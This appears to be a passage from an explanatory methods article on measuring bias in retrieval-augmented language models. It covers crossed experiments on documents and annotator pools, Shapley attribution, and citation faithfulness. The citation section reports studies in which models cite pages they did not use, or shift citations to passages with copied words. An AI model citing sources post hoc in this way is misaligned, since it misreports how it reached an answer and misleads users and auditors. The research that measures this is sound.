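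| Replace one annotator pool's training labels with another's | Question, documents and original model | The labels matter |

Answers can also change by chance, because most models generate text partly at random. Li and colleagues therefore ran each setting ten times in their tests on disputed territories.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) kept each model fixed and replaced the collection of documents it searched. Every model showed more gender bias with stereotyped documents and less with documents that went against the stereotypes. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally had less bias without documents, but stereotyped documents still increased their bias.

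### A crossed experiment

Changing one part at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. A crossed experiment tests every combination, as in the following example with invented numbers.

A research team collects 500 disputed questions and prepares two sets of documents for each, one in English and one in several languages. Two pools of annotators from different countries read the same evidence and label a separate set of training questions. The team trains one copy of a model on each pool's labels. Each copy then answers all 500 questions twice, once with each set of documents. A third panel, which supplied no training labels, has already chosen the answer it accepts for each question. The score is the percentage of answers that match the panel's.

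| Evidence | Trained on pool A's labels | Trained on pool B's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Multilingual | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| Difference | 12 points | 16 points | 4 points |

The team can calculate three effects from the four scores:

retrieval effect = ½ [(72 − 60) + (80 − 64)] = 14

annotation effect = ½ [(64 − 60) + (80 − 72)] = 6

interaction = (80 − 64) − (72 − 60) = 4

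Replacing English documents with multilingual ones raised agreement with the third panel by an average of 14 points (the retrieval effect). Training on pool B's labels instead of pool A's raised it by an average of 6 points (the annotation effect), so pool B is closer to the third panel, though not necessarily more accurate. Multilingual documents helped the model trained on pool B's labels by 4 points more than the model trained on pool A's (the interaction). Perhaps pool B accepted local newspapers as evidence and pool A did not, so only the model trained on pool B's labels learned to rely on them.

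Agreement rises by 20 points from the lowest score to the highest. If the team changes the documents first, the documents account for 12 points and the labels for 8. If it changes the labels first, the labels account for 4 points and the documents for 16. Neither order is more correct, so the formulas average the two. An audit that tested only one model would report a retrieval effect of either 12 or 16 points and would not show that the effect depends on the training labels.

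Chance also affects the interaction more than the other two effects. With 500 independent questions in each cell, the margin of error is about 4 points for the retrieval and annotation effects and about 8 for the interaction, so the true interaction could easily be zero. Asking the same questions in every cell usually narrows these margins. But training a model twice on the same labels can produce different results, so the team should repeat the training several times.

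Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used. When Coelho and colleagues gave Claude access to Wikipedia, the gap between its accuracy on claims from the Global North and its lower accuracy on those from the Global South grew from 14.3 to 29 percentage points, an interaction of nearly 15 points. But the odds of a correct answer (the number right divided by the number not right) were 3.3 times as high for northern claims with or without Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, the ratio was 2.4 in both conditions.

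The gap in points reflects what users experience. The steady ratios suggest a simpler cause, which is that the extra "unclear" answers lowered Claude's score by more points where it was already weaker. The paper's regression cannot confirm or rule this out, because it estimates an effect for each region and each condition but not for their combinations.

### What the model answers without documents

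The team needs to ask the same questions without any documents, because the four cells do not show how much of the agreement the models could have reached from stored knowledge. In that test, the model trained on pool A's labels might score 55% and the one trained on pool B's 57%.

| Evidence | Trained on pool A's labels | Trained on pool B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 57% |
| English | 60% | 64% |
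| Multilingual | 72% | 80% |

English documents raise the models' scores by only 5 to 7 points over their scores without documents, while multilingual documents raise them by 17 to 23. The gap between the two models also grows, from 2 points without documents to 8 with multilingual ones. The labels therefore seem to have changed how the models use documents more than how they answer without them. The team would also run the original model without documents to see which way it was skewed before it was trained on these labels.

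Testing a model without documents shows what it can answer from stored knowledge. It doesn't show that the model relied on this knowledge when it had documents, since it may have taken the same answer from them. Sharma and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using an invented festival and war, but researchers can't avoid it this way when they study real disputes.

Removing the documents can also make a model more cautious. Bakke and Heggelund tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 AVeriTeC claims using only its stored knowledge, and it returned "not enough evidence" for 47% of them. A full fact-checking system built on the same model returned that verdict for only 2.4%. The two gave the same verdict on 31.2% of all claims.

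Most of this disagreement arose because the model alone often answered "not enough evidence". When it answered "supported" or "refuted", the paper's figures imply that the full system gave the same verdict about 63% of the time. About 50% would have matched by chance, given how often each verdict occurred, so stored knowledge only modestly predicted the system's verdicts. Counting every "not enough evidence" as a changed opinion would greatly overstate the influence of the documents.

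### Whether the answers or the scoring changed

Many teams have no third panel and use the same annotators' labels for training and scoring. If they switch to another pool, the score can change because the model answers differently, because the new annotators judge the same answers differently, or both. The team can separate these effects by saving every answer and scoring it with each pool's labels. In the next example, also invented, both models read the same documents.

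| Answers from | Scored with pool A's labels | Scored with pool B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on pool A's labels | 75% | 63% |
| Model trained on pool B's labels | 66% | 74% |

Replacing pool A with pool B throughout would lower a team's score only from 75% to 74%, because two larger changes nearly cancel out. Rescoring the original answers with pool B's labels lowers the score by 12 points, and replacing those answers with the second model's then raises it by 11. A team that saw only the overall change might wrongly conclude that the choice of annotators made no difference. At least 11% of the answers must differ between the models, and the team can find them by comparing the two sets directly.

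*Whose Preferences?* (2024) used a similar design. The researchers trained classifiers on the fairness judgements of different demographic groups, then tested each classifier on the labels of every group in the same category, such as gender. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the data.

Classifiers reproduced the judgements of some groups, including women and people over 38, better than those of others, possibly regardless of whose labels they were trained on. They did not consistently do best on the group that had supplied their training labels. A low score on one group's labels is therefore weak evidence that the training left out that group, because its labels may be harder to predict.

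In the crossed experiment, the fixed panel ensures that differences between the cells come from the answers. But if most of the panel's members come from the same country as pool B, some of the annotation effect may reflect shared opinions. To check this, the team should also rescore all four cells with each pool's labels. If multilingual evidence raises agreement by about 14 points whether the panel or either pool's labels are used, the finding does not depend on the panel. If the gain disappears with pool A's labels, multilingual evidence moves answers towards some people's views and not others'.

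Comparing scores across annotator groups works only if all the groups label the same questions. In the data for *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), they mostly had not, so the researchers could not make this comparison.

### Deleting documents one at a time

If replacing the whole set of documents changes an answer, researchers can look for the document responsible by deleting one and asking again. Comparing only the wording of the answers would miss small effects, so Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, generate an answer from all the documents, then calculate the probability the model assigns to that same answer when some of them are missing.

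Suppose a chatbot says a hospital strike in a Moroccan province is over. It has read a news agency report, a copy of that report on another site, and an article in a local Arabic newspaper. The table shows invented probabilities for its answer.

| Documents supplied | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Local article only | 40% |
| Agency report, its copy, or both | 60% |
| Local article with the agency report, its copy, or both | 80% |

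Together, the three documents raised the probability by 60 points, to 80%, and the agency's story, which appears in two of them, was responsible for most of that. Deleting one document at a time hides the story's effect. The probability stays at 80% without the agency report or without its copy, because the other still contains the same information. It falls to 60% without the local article, so only that article appears to matter, with a contribution of 20 points.

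Information is often repeated within long documents as well as across websites. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long documents and found copies of 59 of them. It also checked a benchmark whose makers used deletion to identify each answer's source and discarded ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated. A method can therefore look reliable on such a benchmark but fail on reprinted news agency stories.

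### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with copies by considering every order in which the documents could arrive. Each document's value is the average amount it adds to the documents already present:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of documents, P is the set of documents that come before document *i* in a given order, and v is how much the answer's probability rises compared with having no documents. The sum covers all n! orders, or six in the Moroccan example.

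| Order of arrival | Agency report adds | Copy adds | Local article adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, copy, local | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Agency, local, copy | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Copy, agency, local | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Copy, local, agency | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Local, agency, copy | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Local, copy, agency | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three values add up to the full 60 points. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists this as one of four properties that define Shapley values. The other three are that two documents that always have the same effect get the same value, a document that never changes anything gets zero, and values calculated for separate scores can be added together. No other rule has all four. The retrieval and annotation effects in the crossed experiment are also Shapley values, calculated for the two changes instead of for documents.

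The international account had more influence than the local one, even though the three documents have equal values. The agency's story appears on two sites, so its 40 points are split between them. A researcher who wants to pay publishers may want this split, but one who is studying perspectives should treat the copies as a single source. Deleting both copies together lowers the probability from 80% to 40%, which shows the story's full effect. To test for language bias, the researcher could delete all the English pages together in the same way.

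Calculating exact values takes a lot of computation because the language model has to be run on every combination of documents. Three documents have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024, and fifty have more than a million billion. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by testing a random sample of combinations and fitting a linear model, which assumes that the effects of separate passages add up. In one example, this took 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

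*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this assumption some support. It also uses a linear model, to predict the bias of answers from the bias of the retrieved documents. When the researchers chose document sets that the model predicted would produce no bias, the answers on a second political dataset were less biased than with ordinary retrieval. But a linear model has to predict that two copies of a report have more effect than one, which is wrong in the Moroccan example.

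Patel and colleagues avoid repeated runs. Their method splits a finished answer into key points, has a language model score how well each document supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those scores. It uses less than 6% of the resources needed for the full calculation. However, it measures how well a document supports the answer, not how much the document influenced it. If the model answered from stored knowledge and a retrieved page happened to agree, the page would still get a high score. The method therefore cannot trace the cause of a skew, though it may be suitable for setting payments to publishers.

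A document's rank can't replace these tests. Randl and colleagues found that generators often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some setups, these mismatches affected more than 70% of questions when the generator received three documents. Counting retrieved pages by country may therefore be a poor guide to which countries' pages shaped the answer.

### Why a citation does not prove influence

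A citation can point to a page that supports a statement even if the model never used that page to write it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support a statement and "contributive attribution" for finding the sources that caused it. A page can also cause a statement without supporting it, for example when a model misreads the page and writes something false.

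Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. If a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that says so, the citation is correct, but the model had almost certainly learned the answer in training and may have looked for a matching page after producing it.

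Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily matching words can mislead a model. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that it had not cited and asked the question again.

For instance, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

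The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than their test can show, because they deliberately added a misleading match. The result shows that wording alone can attract a citation, but not how often this happens with unaltered pages.

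Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of up to 57% with a much larger model. According to Khan and Bhuyan, that figure covered only answers in which the added words reappeared. Selecting answers this way is a poor filter, because in Khan and Bhuyan's own tests 60% to 74% of answers contained the chosen words even when nobody had added them to a passage.

They also show why such tests need an unaltered comparison. When they added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited it again in 79% to 90% of cases, but it did so in 100% of cases without the added words. The added words therefore did not cause the high citation rate. An audit that adds an English page and then counts English citations needs the same comparison, since the model may have cited English pages just as often before.

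Audits of cited sources, such as those in Latin America and Africa, therefore measure which publishers readers can see and visit. This is useful to know, but an answer could cite a Peruvian newspaper and still take its account from an American one.

### What can distort the comparison

Replacing documents in one language with documents in another usually changes more than the language. If researchers translate Spanish articles into English to see whether the model treats them differently, the translation may alter the articles' content or soften their position. They can check for this by translating English articles into Spanish and back. If the model's answers change, translation is at least partly responsible. A bilingual speaker should also check the disputed terms, because translating back can restore a word that the first translation distorted.

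The language of a question is also a clue to where the user lives, as with the Korean question about who was president during the Korean War, so a different answer in English is not necessarily a sign of bias. Researchers can state the user's country in every question and vary it separately from the language. If the answer changes with the country, the model is probably adapting to the user's location. If the answer still changes with the language when the country stays the same, location cannot explain the difference.

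Multilingual documents may also differ from English ones in length, date, relevance and reliability. Li and colleagues found that only 21.5% of their retrieved paragraphs directly discussed who controlled the territory. When they gave GPT-4o documents in the language of the question, its geopolitical bias was much lower with only the relevant paragraphs, or only the irrelevant ones, than with all ten. The paragraphs' viewpoints don't easily explain this result, since the irrelevant ones take no position on the dispute, so the number or mixture of documents apparently matters too.

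In the crossed experiment, the team should therefore match the two sets on these features as far as possible and add a second English set from different publishers. If that set alone raised agreement by 10 points, most of the 14-point retrieval effect could come from a wider choice of outlets rather than from other languages. Switching retrievers is a less precise test because retrievers can differ in quality as well as in the languages they return. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's retriever returned about 1.7 times as many English documents as BGE-M3 but also led to better answers.

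Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes adjust for such differences statistically, as the DeLP correction does. The adjustment can remove only the influences they have measured, and its accuracy depends on how well the regression describes them.

Differences between annotator pools are also easy to mistake for cultural differences. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models could not predict how a person would judge a text from demographic characteristics alone, and learned mainly from examples of each person's own ratings. All of its annotators lived in the United States, so the finding may not apply to differences between countries. Still, small pools can differ by chance. To see by how much, the team could split pool A at random and train a model on each half's labels. If those two models differ by 5 points, a 6-point difference between pools A and B is weak evidence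 that their countries differ.

Commercial products may not show every page they retrieved, as Kerche and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini. Outside researchers can supply their own documents to the same model through its API to see how it handles known evidence, though the consumer product may give the model different instructions. They can also turn off web search where the product allows it, but the company may then use a different model or prompt. Because companies update their products without notice, researchers should run all conditions over the same days and in random order.

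### The closest published studies

Several studies contain part of the crossed experiment. Of these, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) most directly tests the effect of training labels. The study collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Ratings differed between social groups. Men, for example, rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on the preferences of different groups then behaved differently. The study did not vary any retrieved documents, so it cannot show whether evidence would have reduced or increased the differences.

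| Study | Evidence conditions | Whose judgements varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No documents, English, query language, multilingual | Nobody's | Models trained on a second pool's labels |
| *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* | No documents, stereotyped, anti-stereotyped, combined | Nobody's | Models trained on a second pool's labels |
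| Coelho and colleagues | No documents, Wikipedia, source article | Nobody's | A multilingual set and a second pool |
| Bakke and Heggelund | No documents, and searches with different slants | Nobody's | A multilingual set and a second pool |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | No documents, a cultural database, web search | Raters from ten countries | Models trained on different raters' labels |
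| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* | None | Groups whose ratings trained the models | Every cell with documents |
| *Whose Preferences?* | None | Groups whose labels trained and tested the classifiers | Every cell with documents |

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues come closest to varying both the evidence and the raters. They tested whether the effect of retrieval on the ratings of Gemini's stories depended on the raters' country, and found no significant interaction. But the raters only scored finished stories, so this result applies to scoring, not training. With nine raters per country, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

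Li and colleagues have published the documents, in 49 languages, that a full experiment would need. A team could recruit annotators from two countries that claim the same territory, have both groups label the same training questions, and train one copy of a model on each group's labels. Running each copy with the English documents and then with the multilingual ones would cover all four combinations of annotator group and document set. A panel from countries with no claim to the territory could score the answers.
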